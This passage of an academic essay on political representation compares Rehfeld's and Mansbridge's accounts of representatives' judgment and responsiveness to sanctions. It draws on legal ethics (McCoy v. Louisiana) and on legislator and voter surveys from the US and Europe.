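Burke was the member for Bristol, so Bristol's voters could remove him and Liverpool's could not. Everyone in 1774 agreed that he represented Bristol, but they still disagreed about whether he should put Bristol or the nation first. His position also didn't settle how much the threat of defeat should influence him. A member who asked people for their votes may have obligations to them that a hereditary monarch lacks. Rehfeld could answer that these obligations come from making promises, and that a plumber who gives his word has them too.

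### Objectives and means in legal ethics

Written rules partly settle how authority is divided between American lawyers and their clients. The American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) gives the text of Model Rule 1.2, which states adopt with their own changes. Paragraph (a) requires a lawyer to "abide by a client's decisions concerning the objectives of representation" and to consult the client about the means of pursuing them. The Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* has the same wording and lists decisions that belong to the client: whether to settle a case and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

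The rule is less definite about means. According to Minnesota's official comment, clients normally defer to their lawyer's skill on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to the client about expense and concern for others the case might harm. This is normal practice and gives neither side a right to overrule the other. If they disagree about means, they should look for a solution both can accept. If that fails and the disagreement is fundamental, the lawyer may withdraw, and the client may dismiss the lawyer. Pitkin's milder mandate theorists offer a representative a choice similar to the lawyer's, to obey or resign.

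A client can also authorise a lawyer in advance to take specific action without asking again. The lawyer can rely on this authority unless circumstances change materially, but the client can revoke it at any time. The lawyer's position is therefore a limited version of the instructed trustee's.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), a lawyer had made a decision that belonged to his client. Prosecutors had charged Robert McCoy with murdering his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son. McCoy insisted that he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had killed them. Given the evidence, his lawyer, Larry English, did not believe him. English thought the best chance of avoiding a death sentence was to admit the killings and argue that McCoy's mental state had prevented him from forming the intent required for first-degree murder. McCoy objected at every opportunity,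 including in open court. English still told the jury that McCoy had committed the murders, and the jury returned three death verdicts.

The Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. The majority accepted that a lawyer could reasonably see admitting guilt as the best way to avoid execution, but held that the client might not share that objective. He might care most about not admitting that he killed members of his family, or prefer to risk death for a small hope of acquittal. McCoy did not have to show that English's choice had harmed his chances, because the case concerned his autonomy and not his lawyer's competence. The violation was complete once the trial court let English control the decision.

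English might have done well on Rehfeld's three questions. He was trying to save his client's life, he used his own experienced judgment, and McCoy's protests did not sway him. The Court objected that the decision wasn't English's to make. The result also depended on McCoy claiming that decision for himself. The Court distinguished the earlier case *Florida v. Nixon*, in which a lawyer conceded guilt after his generally unresponsive client had neither approved the plan nor protested, so the lawyer had not overridden his client's choice.

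The division between objectives and means does not match Rehfeld's division between aims and judgment. A lawyer's aims, in Rehfeld's sense, are largely settled because she works for a particular client. When McCoy decided that maintaining his innocence mattered more to him than improving his chances of staying alive, he was deciding what his own good consisted of, which Rehfeld treats as a matter of judgment. So the legal rule splits the source of judgment between client and lawyer, with the client's view governing what is worth pursuing and the lawyer's view usually guiding how to pursue it.

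Even so, the client's authority has limits. He can usually get his lawyer to go easy on a third person, but he can't require her to help with a crime or fraud. Under the comments to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* (2015), a lawyer should not let a client's prejudices or animosities dictate how she treats the other side, and should refuse requests for abusive tactics.

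It can also be hard to say which decisions are about objectives. According to a comment to the rule published by the Kansas Courts, sometimes nobody can draw a clear distinction between objectives and means, and the lawyer-client relationship is often "a joint undertaking". The difficulty would be greater in a legislature. Closing a military base is a means of saving public money, but for people whose town depends on the base, keeping it open may be the objective. McCoy was also one man who said plainly and repeatedly what he wanted, whereas the residents of a district may be almost evenly divided. A representative who wanted to leave the objectives to them would first have to decide which of them to follow.

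## Mansbridge's case that judgment and sanction go together

Jane Mansbridge thinks voters can often deal with representatives as a client deals with a lawyer who shares the client's priorities. If they find a candidate who already wants what they want, they can let him use his own judgment and will have little reason to threaten to replace him. Self-reliance and weak responsiveness to sanctions would then tend to occur together, because one careful choice produces both. Rehfeld's table lists them separately, and the two theorists argued about this in the *American Political Science Review* in 2011.

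### Choosing an agent instead of watching one

Economists usually assume that an agent's interests conflict with the principal's. An employee would rather rest than work, so the employer checks on him and rewards or dismisses him accordingly. Mansbridge calls the political version of this the sanctions model. Voters watch their representative, and the fear of defeat makes him act differently than he otherwise would.

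In the selection model, the agent would do much the same without any threat. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, gave two conditions for this model. The agent must want, for reasons of his own, to act roughly as the principal wishes, and the principal must know enough about those reasons, or about the agent's past conduct, to predict what he will do. When both hold, the principal does better to choose the agent carefully and then mostly leave him alone.

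Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, added that the more likely a principal and agent are to share objectives, the more the principal should spend on choosing the agent and the less on supervising them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a charity needs a director for a remote office for five years. Close supervision would prevent any serious misconduct and cost £10,000 a year, or £50,000 in total. The charity could instead spend £25,000 on a thorough search and not supervise, but a director with other aims would then cost it £100,000. If the search finds a like-minded director nine times in ten, its expected cost is £25,000 plus a tenth of £100,000, or £35,000, and the charity should search. If the search succeeds only half the time, its expected cost is £75,000 and supervision is cheaper.

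Mansbridge thought selection works best when agents face decisions nobody can predict, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. A principal can't write instructions for an event nobody foresaw. Legislators elected in 2018 were voting on pandemic measures two years later, and their voters had to rely on whatever they had learned about each member's general outlook.

Monitoring is hardest when the important work happens in private. Mansbridge pointed out that negotiators need to show the other side that they understand its position, which is risky when their own supporters are listening. She would let representatives negotiate in private as long as they publish their reasons and the facts behind them, as the US Supreme Court does.

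Elections are also a clumsy punishment. A voter has one yes or no to cover several years of decisions, so a defeated member may never learn which of them led to his defeat. Campaigns favour attacks that fit into a few seconds of television, and a member who fears such attacks has a reason to avoid any policy that takes a long time to explain or to show results.

Mansbridge also believed that threats damage the motives that make an agent worth choosing. She cited an experiment published in 1971 by the psychologist Edward Deci, in which people solved three-dimensional puzzles in three sessions. Nobody was paid in the first session. In the second, the experimenter paid some of them for each puzzle they finished. In the third, the experimenter left the room, and the people who had been paid did fewer puzzles than the others. She inferred that legislators who believe in their work will do it less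 well under tight control.

That is a large extrapolation from paying people to do puzzles. But if Mansbridge is right, a representative under constant threat is unlikely to follow his own convictions for long, because the threats will gradually weaken them. Madison expected the opposite when he proposed frequent elections to keep lawmakers virtuous.

### Selection at the core, sanctions at the periphery

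Mansbridge's model keeps a role for sanctions. In the journal version of her paper, *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2009), she held that the two motivations are always mixed. In a passage that *Measuring representation* (2016) reproduces, she described a system with "selection at its core and sanctions at its periphery". In such a system, a representative does what voters want mostly because they chose someone honest, competent and like-minded. Sanctions correct him lightly, and only where it matters most.

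Voters can keep this periphery small if someone else will alert them to wrongdoing. Mansbridge borrowed a distinction from the political scientists Matthew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz between "police patrols", which involve constant checking, and "fire alarms", which prompt checks when someone complains. Voters who trust their member can wait for a citizen or an interest group to raise the alarm. Colleagues who care about their profession's reputation also watch one another. Mansbridge still wanted some outside sanctions because she thought a system that relies mainly on members' convictions could break down without them.

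Voters who rarely threaten their representative may still want to hear from him. Mansbridge recalled an older sense of accountability, in which an agent gives an account of what he did and why. She called this narrative accountability, and deliberative accountability when the principal can answer back. She suggested that citizens who collect enough signatures should be able to force officials to defend an unpopular policy at a public hearing. Pitkin's rule also requires a representative to explain himself when he goes against his constituents' wishes, and both writers see value in the explanation even without a threat behind it.

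Mansbridge (2010) argues in *Against Accountability* that how much sanctioning a country needs depends largely on how corrupt it is. Citizens of a corrupt regime can't assume that officials share their purposes, so they have to monitor and punish those officials. The claim that judgment and sanction go together therefore applies to relatively clean democracies.

Even there, voters may struggle to get good information about a candidate's motives, which is the second condition. Mansbridge thought campaigns distort the facts and acknowledged that this was the crucial problem for both her own model and the sanctions model. She wanted better discussion before elections and easy ways to keep or remove a representative afterwards. She objected to term limits because they force out members voters want to keep, and to the advantages of incumbents because they protect members voters want to replace.

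Easy removal seems to bring back the threat of sanction, because a member whom voters replace only because his views have drifted from theirs loses his seat just as he would if they wanted to punish him. Fumagalli (2018), in *Democratic representation and democratic sanctions*, argued that citizens' right to sanction their representatives is consistent with the selection model, since Mansbridge also lets voters replace the people they select. The right and the model are compatible if we separate the existence of a sanction from its effect on the representative, as Rehfeld's definition does. Mansbridge's ideal member could lose his seat at any election but rarely votes with that in mind.

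### Why she would drop the trustee

Mansbridge argued that voters have power over their representative in the sanctions model and over the legislature in the selection model. This was her answer to the concern that a representative who mostly ignores the threat of defeat may seem undemocratic. For example, 45 members of a 100-member chamber might want to close military bases. If the public comes to agree with them, voters can replace ten opponents of closure with ten supporters at the next election, and the chamber will then vote for closure by 55 to 45. The voters get what they want without any member changing his mind or giving in to a threat.

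A researcher who measured how much each of the 100 members responded to sanctions would find no response and might wrongly conclude that voters had no influence. This helps explain why Mansbridge, in her 2011 reply to Rehfeld, wanted researchers to look beyond individual representatives. She also drew on what she called surrogate representation, in which a legislator acts for people outside his district. Those people can't vote him out, so he must have some other reason to help them.

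She also wanted to know how people's beliefs about the facts interact with their views of what a representative ought to do. A member who thinks her voters know a lot about farming may conclude that she should follow them on farming. Her source of judgment would then depend partly on what her voters are like, and a researcher who studied only the member could miss that.

In the same reply, Mansbridge proposed replacing the concept of the trustee with a selection model, in which representatives are both relatively self-reliant in judgment and relatively unresponsive to sanctions. She had explained in 2005 why she disliked the word "trustee". A trustee manages property for people who supposedly can't manage it well themselves, so the term suggests that representatives are wiser than their voters, whereas voters in the selection model often look for someone like themselves. The term also implies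 concern for the whole nation, but voters might select a representative because he will fight for benefits for their own group.

Mansbridge therefore separated aims from judgment and sanction, as Rehfeld did, but they disagreed about whether to separate judgment from sanction. The table below sorts Rehfeld's eight types by judgment and sanction alone.

| | Weakly moved by sanctions | Strongly moved by sanctions |
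|---|---|---|
| Relies on own judgment | Burkean trustee, volunteer | Madisonian lawmaker, professional |
| Relies on others' judgment | Civil servant, ambassador | Anti-Federalist, pared-down delegate |

The selection model describes the top-left cell, and the sanctions model roughly describes the bottom-right. Mansbridge's account suggests why the other two cells might be nearly empty: voters who trust a member have little need to threaten him, and voters who distrust him will not want him to rely on his own judgment.

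The bottom-left cell is a problem for this reasoning because a member may believe most deeply that he ought to follow his constituents. An independent delegate with a safe seat defers to them even though he has nobody to fear. Voters might select him because he defers, so careful selection can produce dependence as easily as self-reliance.

Parties raise the same difficulty. Mansbridge observed that European voters often select a party, whose platform comes partly from its activists' own convictions. A backbencher who follows the platform out of loyalty relies on the party's judgment without needing a threat, while the party as a whole acts on its own judgment. If Mansbridge counted both the delegate and the backbencher as successes of selection, selection would explain why they resist sanctions, but it would not show that people who resist sanctions rely on their own judgment.

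### Rehfeld's rejoinder

Rehfeld thought he and Mansbridge disagreed mainly about concepts, and he traced their disagreements to Pitkin's idea that representation is a "single highly complex concept". He preferred a separate concept for each form of representation. His 2009 article was partly a response to the four forms Mansbridge described in 2003. In 2011 he accepted that two of them, if narrowed to one side of the relationship, could usefully describe what a representative does. These were "promissory" representation, in which he keeps his campaign promises, and "anticipatory" representation, in which he does what he expects voters to reward at the next election.

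The imaginary chamber shows what he could gain by considering one side at a time. Each member stayed the same, but voters replaced some of them. If policy later stopped following public opinion, a researcher would want to know whether candidates had begun to hide their aims or voters had found it harder to remove incumbents. A single term for both a member's steadiness and voters' power to replace him would make those explanations harder to tell apart.

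Rehfeld also objected to supplementing Mansbridge's concepts with substantive accounts of representation, which concern whether a representative really serves people. He thought this would make the concepts less useful in practice. For example, if a researcher defines self-steering representatives as ones who serve their voters well, she can no longer ask whether they do.

Mansbridge and Rehfeld disagree most deeply about whether concepts should follow the combinations of features that occur in real politics or mark every possible combination. Rehfeld rejected the view that empirical regularity should guide how concepts are formed, so an empty cell in his table did not trouble him.

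There is a good case for basing categories on features that usually occur together. A researcher with eight categories may spend years on distinctions that hardly ever matter among actual legislators. One word for a common pair of features also lets people infer one from the other, as a voter might when she learns that a candidate thinks for himself and expects him to withstand pressure. The two features may also have a common cause. Mansbridge's term draws attention to selection as a possible cause, whereas "self-reliant and gyroscopic" only lists two properties.

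However, we can find that two features go together only if we define them separately. "Self-reliant representatives resist sanctions" is a finding only if a self-reliant representative could have responded to sanctions. If self-reliance already includes resistance, the sentence is true whatever legislators do. Mansbridge herself needs both terms to describe her representatives as self-reliant and unresponsive. Similarly, tall people tend to weigh more, but doctors measure both height and weight, partly because the patients who don't fit the pattern may be the ones who need attention.

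A pattern among elected politicians in clean democracies may also fail among the other decision makers Rehfeld had in mind. Many doctors in a hospital may both rely on their own judgment and worry about dismissal, even if few legislators do both.

Rehfeld has the better argument about the definitions, but Mansbridge would lose very little by accepting it. She could use his terms to claim that self-reliance and resistance to sanctions usually occur together in democracies with little corruption because voters choose carefully. Political scientists could then look for the exceptions. According to Mansbridge, political scientists in the early 1960s described selection as one of two ways constituents control a representative, but the sanctions model eclipsed it after the 1970s, even though the data seemed to favour selection in many circumstances.

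### An agent who trusts his own judgment and gives in

The Madisonian lawmaker is in the top-right cell, so he is a test case for both theorists. In lecture slides on a formal model, the economist Eric Maskin shows how much an official must care about re-election before she abandons her own view.

She serves one term and then runs again. She gains G from taking the action she prefers and R from the perks of each term in office. She discounts the next term's benefits by a factor β. Suppose she prefers action b, the public prefers action a, and voters will re-elect her only if she chooses a. Her perks this term are the same either way. If she chooses b, she gains G now and nothing later. If she chooses a, she gains nothing now but can expect β(G + R), because next term she will have the perks and can do as she likes. So she chooses a whenever β(G + R) is greater than G.

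If G is 10, R is 5 and β is 0.8, giving in is worth 12 and standing firm is worth 10, so she gives in. If R falls to 2, giving in is worth only 9.6, so she stands firm. Maskin finds that when the desire for re-election is as strong as in the first case, officials take the popular action whether or not it is the best one. He calls this pandering.

This result supports Mansbridge's doubts about the type. During the first term, the official's judgment makes no difference to what she does, and voters would have got the same decision from a pared-down delegate. Mansbridge's response should depend on the official's aims. If the official wants something different from what her voters want, they chose badly and need better selection, since only the threat of sanction keeps her in line until her last term. If she wants what they want but knows more about how to get it, they chose well and need weaker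 sanctions, since the threat deprives them of the judgment they chose her for.

Rehfeld could point out that the official's own view still matters, because she will act on it once she no longer has to face the voters. A delegate who shared his constituents' opinion would go on voting as before. So the type of official matters to anyone considering term limits or secret votes, even if nobody can detect it in a first-term voting record.

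The model gives G the same size in both terms, but real decisions vary in importance. An official who cares a little about parking and a great deal about war might give in on parking and stand firm on war. Her judgment would then show in her votes, and she would look much like Mansbridge's selected representative, who mostly directs himself but sometimes yields. Mansbridge held that the two motivations are always mixed, so she has no reason to treat such an official as an anomaly.

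Mansbridge might worry, however, about when this official yields. She wanted sanctions to work in the most important places, but the official gives in on the questions the official cares about least. If voters care most about the same questions as the official, a light threat will fail where they need it, and they will have to depend on having chosen someone who agrees with them.

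## Other ways to divide the trustee–delegate question

Mansbridge wanted to merge two of Rehfeld's distinctions. Other scholars agree with Rehfeld that the traditional dispute combines several questions but disagree about which ones. Some leave out sanctions, while others ask who starts the process of representation and when voters control it. The political theorist Lisa Disch doubts that constituents have a judgment of their own for a representative to follow.

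### Focus and style

Eulau, Wahlke and colleagues (1959), in *The Role of the Representative*, distinguished the focus of representation (whom a legislator serves) from its style (whether he follows instructions or his own judgment). They used "trustee" and "delegate" only for style, so neither word implied whether he served the nation or his district, and a legislator devoted to one town could still be a trustee.

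They tested the division by interviewing members of the legislatures of California, New Jersey, Ohio and Tennessee, a survey that Wahlke and Eulau (1992) describe in *Legislative Behavior Study, 1957*. They reached every legislator in New Jersey and more than nine in ten elsewhere, and interviews averaged about two hours. According to Kielhorn's *Rollenorientierungen von Abgeordneten in Europa*, a German study of how European legislators see their role, the most important question was an open one, in which interviewers asked legislators to describe their job and added, "what are the most important things you should do here?"

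The researchers then split each answer into separate statements. They inferred a legislator's style from what he said about how he decided, and his focus from what he said about the purpose of the job. Some answers were too vague to classify. Legislators could talk about representation in their own words, but Kielhorn points out that the researchers had drawn up their categories beforehand and that such a survey is hard to repeat. A legislator might also have left out his constituents' opinions only because he was thinking about committee work that day.

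Many legislators described a mixture of the two styles, and Eulau and colleagues called them "politicos". *Multi-member Districts and Representational Roles in U.S. State Legislatures* (Cooper and Richardson, 2004) gives the results for each state. In Tennessee 81% of legislators were trustees, 13% politicos and 6% delegates. In the other three states between 55% and 61% were trustees, and no more than 20% were delegates. In 2003 Cooper and Richardson asked legislators in eight states a simpler question, using a seven-point scale from voting strictly on voters' preferences to using one's own best judgment. Trustees again outnumbered delegates in all eight states, but the question did not measure whom the legislators were trying to serve.

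Surveys that mix focus with style can be hard to interpret. Kielhorn describes one in which members of the German Bundestag had to say whether they mainly represented their voters, their party's goals or particular social groups, or felt bound to nobody and followed their own judgment. A member who used her own judgment on behalf of her voters had two correct answers. Kielhorn's own table crosses the two styles with four focuses, which are nation, party, constituency and interest group. The result is eight types, as many as in Rehfeld's table, but Kielhorn's does not include sanctions. He left the types unnamed because a label such as "party soldier" has associations that are not part of the definition.

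Rehfeld's "source of judgment" avoids a difficulty with the idea of instructions. A district can instruct its own member, but it is less clear who could instruct a member on behalf of the whole state. Eulau and colleagues acknowledged that a party or pressure group with state-wide support might do so, but treated such groups as a separate matter. In Rehfeld's terms, a member can adopt his constituents' opinion of what would be best for the state without anyone having to speak for the state as a whole.

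Eulau later came to think that researchers focused too much on whether legislators and constituents agreed about policy. Eulau and Karps (1977), in *The Puzzle of Representation*, divided a representative's responsiveness into policy, service, allocation and symbolic parts. Besides voting as constituents wish, a member can help individuals with their problems, win public money for the district, or make gestures that show people he cares about them. A member who ignores constituents' opinions on policy may still be responsive in these other ways.

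### The case for leaving sanction out

Doherty (2015), in *The Public's Concept of Representation*, adopted Rehfeld's first two distinctions and dropped the third. He was studying what type of representation Americans want, and he thought responsiveness to sanctions concerned what people want to motivate their representatives. Janda (1961), in *Democratic Theory and Legislative Behavior*, had similarly distinguished a legislator's idea of his job, such as acting as a delegate for his district, from his wish to be re-elected. Janda had interviewed 240 candidates for the Indiana legislature, and he allowed that either motive could guide what a legislator did. In an article for the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (1968), he added a third motive, expressing one's own attitudes, and noted that a single act may have several motives.

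This is a reasonable position. If a member votes as her constituents wish and for their benefit, they have received the representation they wanted, whether she acted from duty or fear. Researchers can also ask legislators how they understand their job, but few legislators would tell an interviewer that they are afraid of losing.

Leaving sanctions out of the types also makes it easy to study them as a cause. Eulau and colleagues found that, both inside and outside metropolitan areas, legislators from closely contested districts differed from those from one-party districts in how often they spoke of serving the district or the state. Cooper and Richardson (2006), in *Institutions and Representational Roles in American State Legislatures*, found that legislators under term limits, who eventually can't stand again, were more likely to call themselves trustees. But they also cite a study of votes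 in every state chamber that found no sign that constituents' preferences mattered less where term limits applied. Term limits may have changed how legislators describe themselves more than how they vote.

But Rehfeld's types allow such studies too, because he defined responsiveness separately from judgment.

The line between type and motive is also less clear than Doherty suggests, because whose good a representative pursues is partly a question of motive. One member may vote for a new road because it will help her town, and another because it will speed up freight across the country. If only the vote matters, this difference in focus should be left out of the classification too. If their reasons matter, it is hard to see why fear of losing office should be the only one left out.

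Doherty thinks people might want a representative who follows the district's opinion because this arrangement requires little trust, since representatives can simply reflect their constituents' preferences in exchange for re-election. So the appeal of this type depends partly on re-election, which he set aside. A survey with two questions can measure whose interests and whose opinions people think should prevail, but not whether they want a representative who would stand firm against them.

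### Who starts, and when voters control

Andeweg and Thomassen (2005), in *Modes of Political Representation*, wanted to replace the trustee–delegate distinction. They took Pitkin's argument to mean that the old controversy has no answer. They also quoted two scholars of French politics, Philip Converse and Roy Pierce, who imagined a scale from 0, for a pure Burkean, to 1, for a legislator who follows his district on every decision. Converse and Pierce doubted that many real legislators would fall much outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7, which would make nearly all of them politicos. Finally, the distinction suits legislators with their own districts better than it suits those in the Netherlands, which had strong parties and no districts.

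Since 1972, researchers had asked Dutch MPs whether a member should vote according to the views of his party's voters or his own.

| Answer | 1972 | 1979 | 1990 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment (trustee) | 71% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| It depends (politico) | 22% | 29% | 34% | 40% |
| Party's voters (delegate) | 7% | 7% | 10% | 21% |

Andeweg and Thomassen emphasised the growth of the middle group, although the share of delegates also tripled. In the recorded 2001 interviews, even MPs who chose one side objected to the question. One said, "It does not work that way," and another called it silly.

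They proposed two other questions. The first is whether representation runs from below, with politicians translating voters' existing views into policy, or from above, with politicians forming their own views and seeking voters' support for them. The second is whether voters exercise control beforehand, by comparing candidates and their plans, or afterward, by judging what politicians have done. Combining the answers gives four modes of representation. The table shows the share of Dutch MPs who preferred each mode in 2001 and the share of voters who did so in 2003.

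| | Control before the fact | Control after the fact |
|---|---|---|
| From below | Delegation: MPs 19%, voters 52% | Responsiveness: MPs 15%, voters 25% |
| From above | Authorisation: MPs 44%, voters 18% | Accountability: MPs 21%, voters 5% |

Under authorisation, a party writes a programme, and the voters who choose it permit the party to carry it out. Under accountability, politicians may do things nobody asked for, expecting voters to approve of the results. Under responsiveness, which has a different meaning here from Rehfeld's, politicians keep watching opinion and adjust to it because they want to please voters or fear them.

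The two dimensions were nearly independent. Andeweg and Thomassen measured their association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the answers to two questions are unrelated and 1 when the answers to one can be predicted perfectly from the answers to the other. It was 0.12 for MPs and below 0.09 in both surveys of voters.

They also concluded that their four modes were unrelated to the old trustee and delegate styles, but the evidence for this is weaker. The association among MPs was 0.32, which they discounted because it was not statistically significant. Significance tests estimate how easily chance could produce a result in a random sample, but they had tried to interview every MP and nearly succeeded, as they acknowledged in a note. The old and new divisions may therefore overlap somewhat, although the measure of association tends to run high when a small group is spread over many categories.

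MPs' answers were consistent with how they said they spent their time. Those who preferred responsiveness reported spending about 19 hours a week in contact with citizens and social organisations, compared with about 11 hours for those who preferred authorisation. Experience seemed to matter too. Among MPs who had served more than eight years, 91% thought elections were mainly about plans for the future, compared with about half of those who had served less than four.

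Andeweg and Thomassen had evidence that voters' answers were fairly stable. Three-quarters of voters who answered the question about direction in both 2002 and 2003 gave the same answer each time. But over three-quarters of voters chose "from below" each year, so people answering at random in those proportions would have matched about 65% of the time.

Rehfeld has a good reply to the case for abandoning the old question. An MP might say "it depends" because he follows voters on farming and his own judgment on treaties. Another might say it because he wants to follow his own judgment but is afraid to before an election. Rehfeld's distinction between judgment and sanction would separate these two answers. The MPs' complaints may show that the question asked too many things at once, which was Rehfeld's own diagnosis.

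The new questions also met resistance. When asked whether elections were mainly about the past or the future, 28% of MPs would not choose. One argued that nobody votes for a politician whose record gives them no confidence in his promises. This is a serious objection to separating the two kinds of control, because voters may look at a politician's past mainly to predict what he will do next. A defeat would then be partly a punishment and partly a choice of someone better.

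Neither dimension distinguishes politicians by whose good they pursue. One party might seek support for a plan that would enrich its own members, and another for a plan that would help the whole country, and both would count as representation from above.

### Do constituents have a judgment to follow?

In the Dutch surveys, MPs and voters disagreed most clearly about the direction of representation. Two-thirds of MPs thought it more important to seek support for their party's views than to translate citizens' views into policy, while at least three-quarters of voters thought the opposite. The surveys measured what people considered important, not how far Dutch politicians actually shaped opinion. But representation from above makes sense only if voters can acquire their preferences during a campaign.

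Disch went further in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011). She argued that citizens form many of their political preferences through representation. Politicians, parties and campaigners offer competing descriptions of a problem, and people work out what they want partly by responding to them. She relied on experiments in which people's opinions changed with the framing of a question. These results had worried other scholars, because opinions that change so easily seem a poor guide for government. Disch thought they were wrong to expect preferences to exist beforehand. She argued for judging a representative system partly by whether citizens can question and object to what their representatives claim on their behalf.

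This complicates the idea of a source of judgment. Suppose a legislator tells her town that closing its military base would be a disaster. The residents had hardly thought about it, but she convinces them, then votes against closure because they want her to. It is unclear whether she has followed the town's judgment or her own.

Rehfeld set the problem aside by treating preferences as fixed. At the moment of the vote, the town has an opinion, wherever it came from, and the member either defers to it or doesn't. This is a sensible way to classify a single decision. One can ask how she would have voted if the town had remained unconvinced. She was relying on the town's judgment if she would have voted for closure, and on her own if she would still have voted against it. Most opinions come partly from other people, and a doctor who accepts a patient's refusal of surgery is respecting the patient's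 decision even if another doctor's advice led to it.

However, the simplification does not distinguish a member who follows an opinion she created from one who follows an opinion that already existed. Over ten years, a skilful politician could defer to her constituents at every vote while gradually persuading them of everything she believed at the start. Rehfeld's table would classify her as dependent throughout, and a researcher who measured congruence would give her a high score.

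Assuming that voters' preferences are fixed also makes responsiveness harder to judge. A member who has won over angry voters may look unresponsive to the threat of sanctions when she has removed that threat.

Aims may depend on representation too. "The taxpayers" or "the coastal towns" sometimes become a group with a recognised common interest only after somebody begins to speak for them, so a representative may have helped create the group whose good she pursues.

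The strongest version of Disch's claim, that constituents never have a judgment apart from their representatives, is hard to believe. Burke explained himself at length to Bristol's voters in 1780, and they still didn't want him. People who work at a military base know they want to keep their jobs without a politician telling them. Her argument is much more persuasive about matters voters rarely think about, such as pension fund regulation, where most people have no settled opinion until someone asks for their support.

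Andeweg and Thomassen suggest tracking the positions of parties and their voters over several years to see which moves towards the other. If voters usually move, whose judgment a representative follows would matter less than how voters formed their own.

### What each division can express

Suppose a party persuades a town that its base should become a commercial port. The town elects the party's candidate, who promises to vote to close the base. She thinks the party knows best and believes a representative should keep her word even if people turn against her.

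In their 1957 interviews, Eulau and colleagues would have recorded what she believed a representative should do. Rehfeld's three distinctions leave this out because they describe how she actually decides. If she gave in at the first hostile opinion poll, she could still have the same idea of the job while failing to live up to it. Kielhorn's four focuses would also help here by distinguishing her loyalty to the party from her concern for the town.

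Andeweg and Thomassen's questions apply to the residents as well as to the candidate. She may think it was enough to put the plan to the town and win, while the residents may think the party should have begun by asking them what they wanted. Rehfeld's types describe one decision maker at a time, so they cannot capture this disagreement about how the relationship should work. On Disch's account, the town's wish for a port would have come from the campaign, and it would matter whether opponents of the port had a real chance to be heard.

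Now suppose the town changes its mind a month before the vote and threatens to remove her. Whether the base closes may depend on how much she minds losing her seat. Rehfeld's third distinction covers this, whereas focus and style describe only whom she serves and whose opinion guides her, and the Dutch typology describes only when voters exercise control.

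## Evidence on whether the three vary separately in politics

Rehfeld's definitions allow eight types of representative, but Mansbridge expected voters in democracies with little corruption to elect mostly members who think for themselves and pay little attention to threats of sanction. Studies of which features go together usually cover two of the distinctions at a time, and none of those below measured all three in the same legislators.

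### Interests and judgment in eleven parliaments

Kielhorn analysed a written survey of members of parliament in eleven European Union countries. In total, 1,367 members, or 38%, replied between April 1996 and July 1997. Response rates ranged from 15% in Italy to 90% in Sweden.

Members rated how important it was to represent the whole nation, their district, their party, their party's voters and a particular interest group. Kielhorn treated a party and its voters as one group, and took the group a member rated highest as that member's focus. Only 49% of members had a single highest rating, and the rest tied two or more groups for highest. He set aside the few who rated everything equally because he couldn't tell whether they had no firm view or hadn't taken the question seriously.

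Members were also asked whether their own judgment, their party's view or the view of their party's voters mattered most when they made decisions in parliament. Overall, 73% chose their own judgment, but the share ranged from 96% in Germany to 28% in Spain. The Swedish questionnaire did not include this question.

Kielhorn expected members who represented a large and varied group to rely more on their own judgment. A party can tell a member what to do more easily than a nation can, because it holds meetings and takes positions. The table shows the results for members with a single focus, weighted so that each country counts equally.

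| Member mainly represents | Relies on own judgment | Follows party or its voters | Number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 84% | 16% | 196 |
| District | 73% | 27% | 97 |
| Interest group | 59% | 41% | 34 |
| Party | 58% | 42% | 103 |

The differences are in the direction he expected, but he considered the link weak. Cramér's V comes to about 0.25 for these four groups, compared with 0.12 for the two questions put to Dutch MPs. Whatever a member's focus, the best guess would still be that he relied on his own judgment.

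Some of this association may come from the questionnaire. The only opinions it let members choose were their own, their party's and those of their party's voters. A member who represented his district and followed its opinion therefore had no suitable answer, while one who represented his party and deferred to it had two. Kielhorn left the district out because he thought party voters were the more important constituency in most of Europe. The 27% of district representatives who didn't rely on their own judgment were therefore following a party or its voters, so the table provides little evidence about the traditional delegate.

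Later studies that did look at regions found a similar pattern. *Nature and Outcome of Representation* (Önnudóttir, 2015) reports that delegates more often see themselves as representing their region, and trustees the nation. Drawing on other scholars, Önnudóttir traces the instructed delegate to feudal assemblies, where regions sent people to defend them against the king, mainly over taxes. The people whose interests were at stake also gave the instructions, which may partly explain why representing a region and following instructions still go together.

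All these studies depend on how legislators describe themselves. Kielhorn mentions that Germany's constitution protects a member's freedom to decide, so German members had good reason to give the approved answer. He also quotes two scholars who called style a "Sunday suit" that MPs put on for show. But the descriptions have some connection with behaviour. Cooper and Richardson estimated that a pure delegate in an American state legislature had a 67% chance of holding office hours for constituents at least weekly, compared with 43% for a pure trustee.

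### What Americans want from a representative

Doherty studied interests and judgment from the voters' side. He used the 2010 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of Americans, in which 1,542 respondents answered all his questions. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four conflicts that a member of Congress might face, and the respondent moved a slider towards the option they thought the member should choose.

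| Conflict | Respondents | Leaned towards the second option |
|---|---|---|
| What the district wants, or what the country wants | 429 | 37% |
| What the member thinks best for the district, or best for the country | 362 | 68% |
| What the district wants, or what the member thinks best for it | 382 | 43% |
| What the country wants, or what the member thinks best for it | 369 | 51% |

Respondents put the district's wishes above the country's, but the country's good above the district's. A survey that asked only whether members should put the district or the country first would not have shown this.

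Doherty treated the first two conflicts as the same choice between a local and a national focus, but they are different choices by Rehfeld's definitions. In the first, the member chooses whose opinion to follow, and the people of a district can have an opinion about what is good for the country. In the second, he relies on his own judgment either way and chooses only whom to help.

The two results may therefore be compatible. Many Americans may want a member to serve the country while relying on his constituents' judgment of what would serve it, as Rehfeld's civil servant and Anti-Federalist do. Doherty's design can't confirm this because each respondent saw only one conflict. Another, simpler explanation is that respondents thought listening to constituents was part of a member's job but disliked a politician knowingly choosing something worse for the country.

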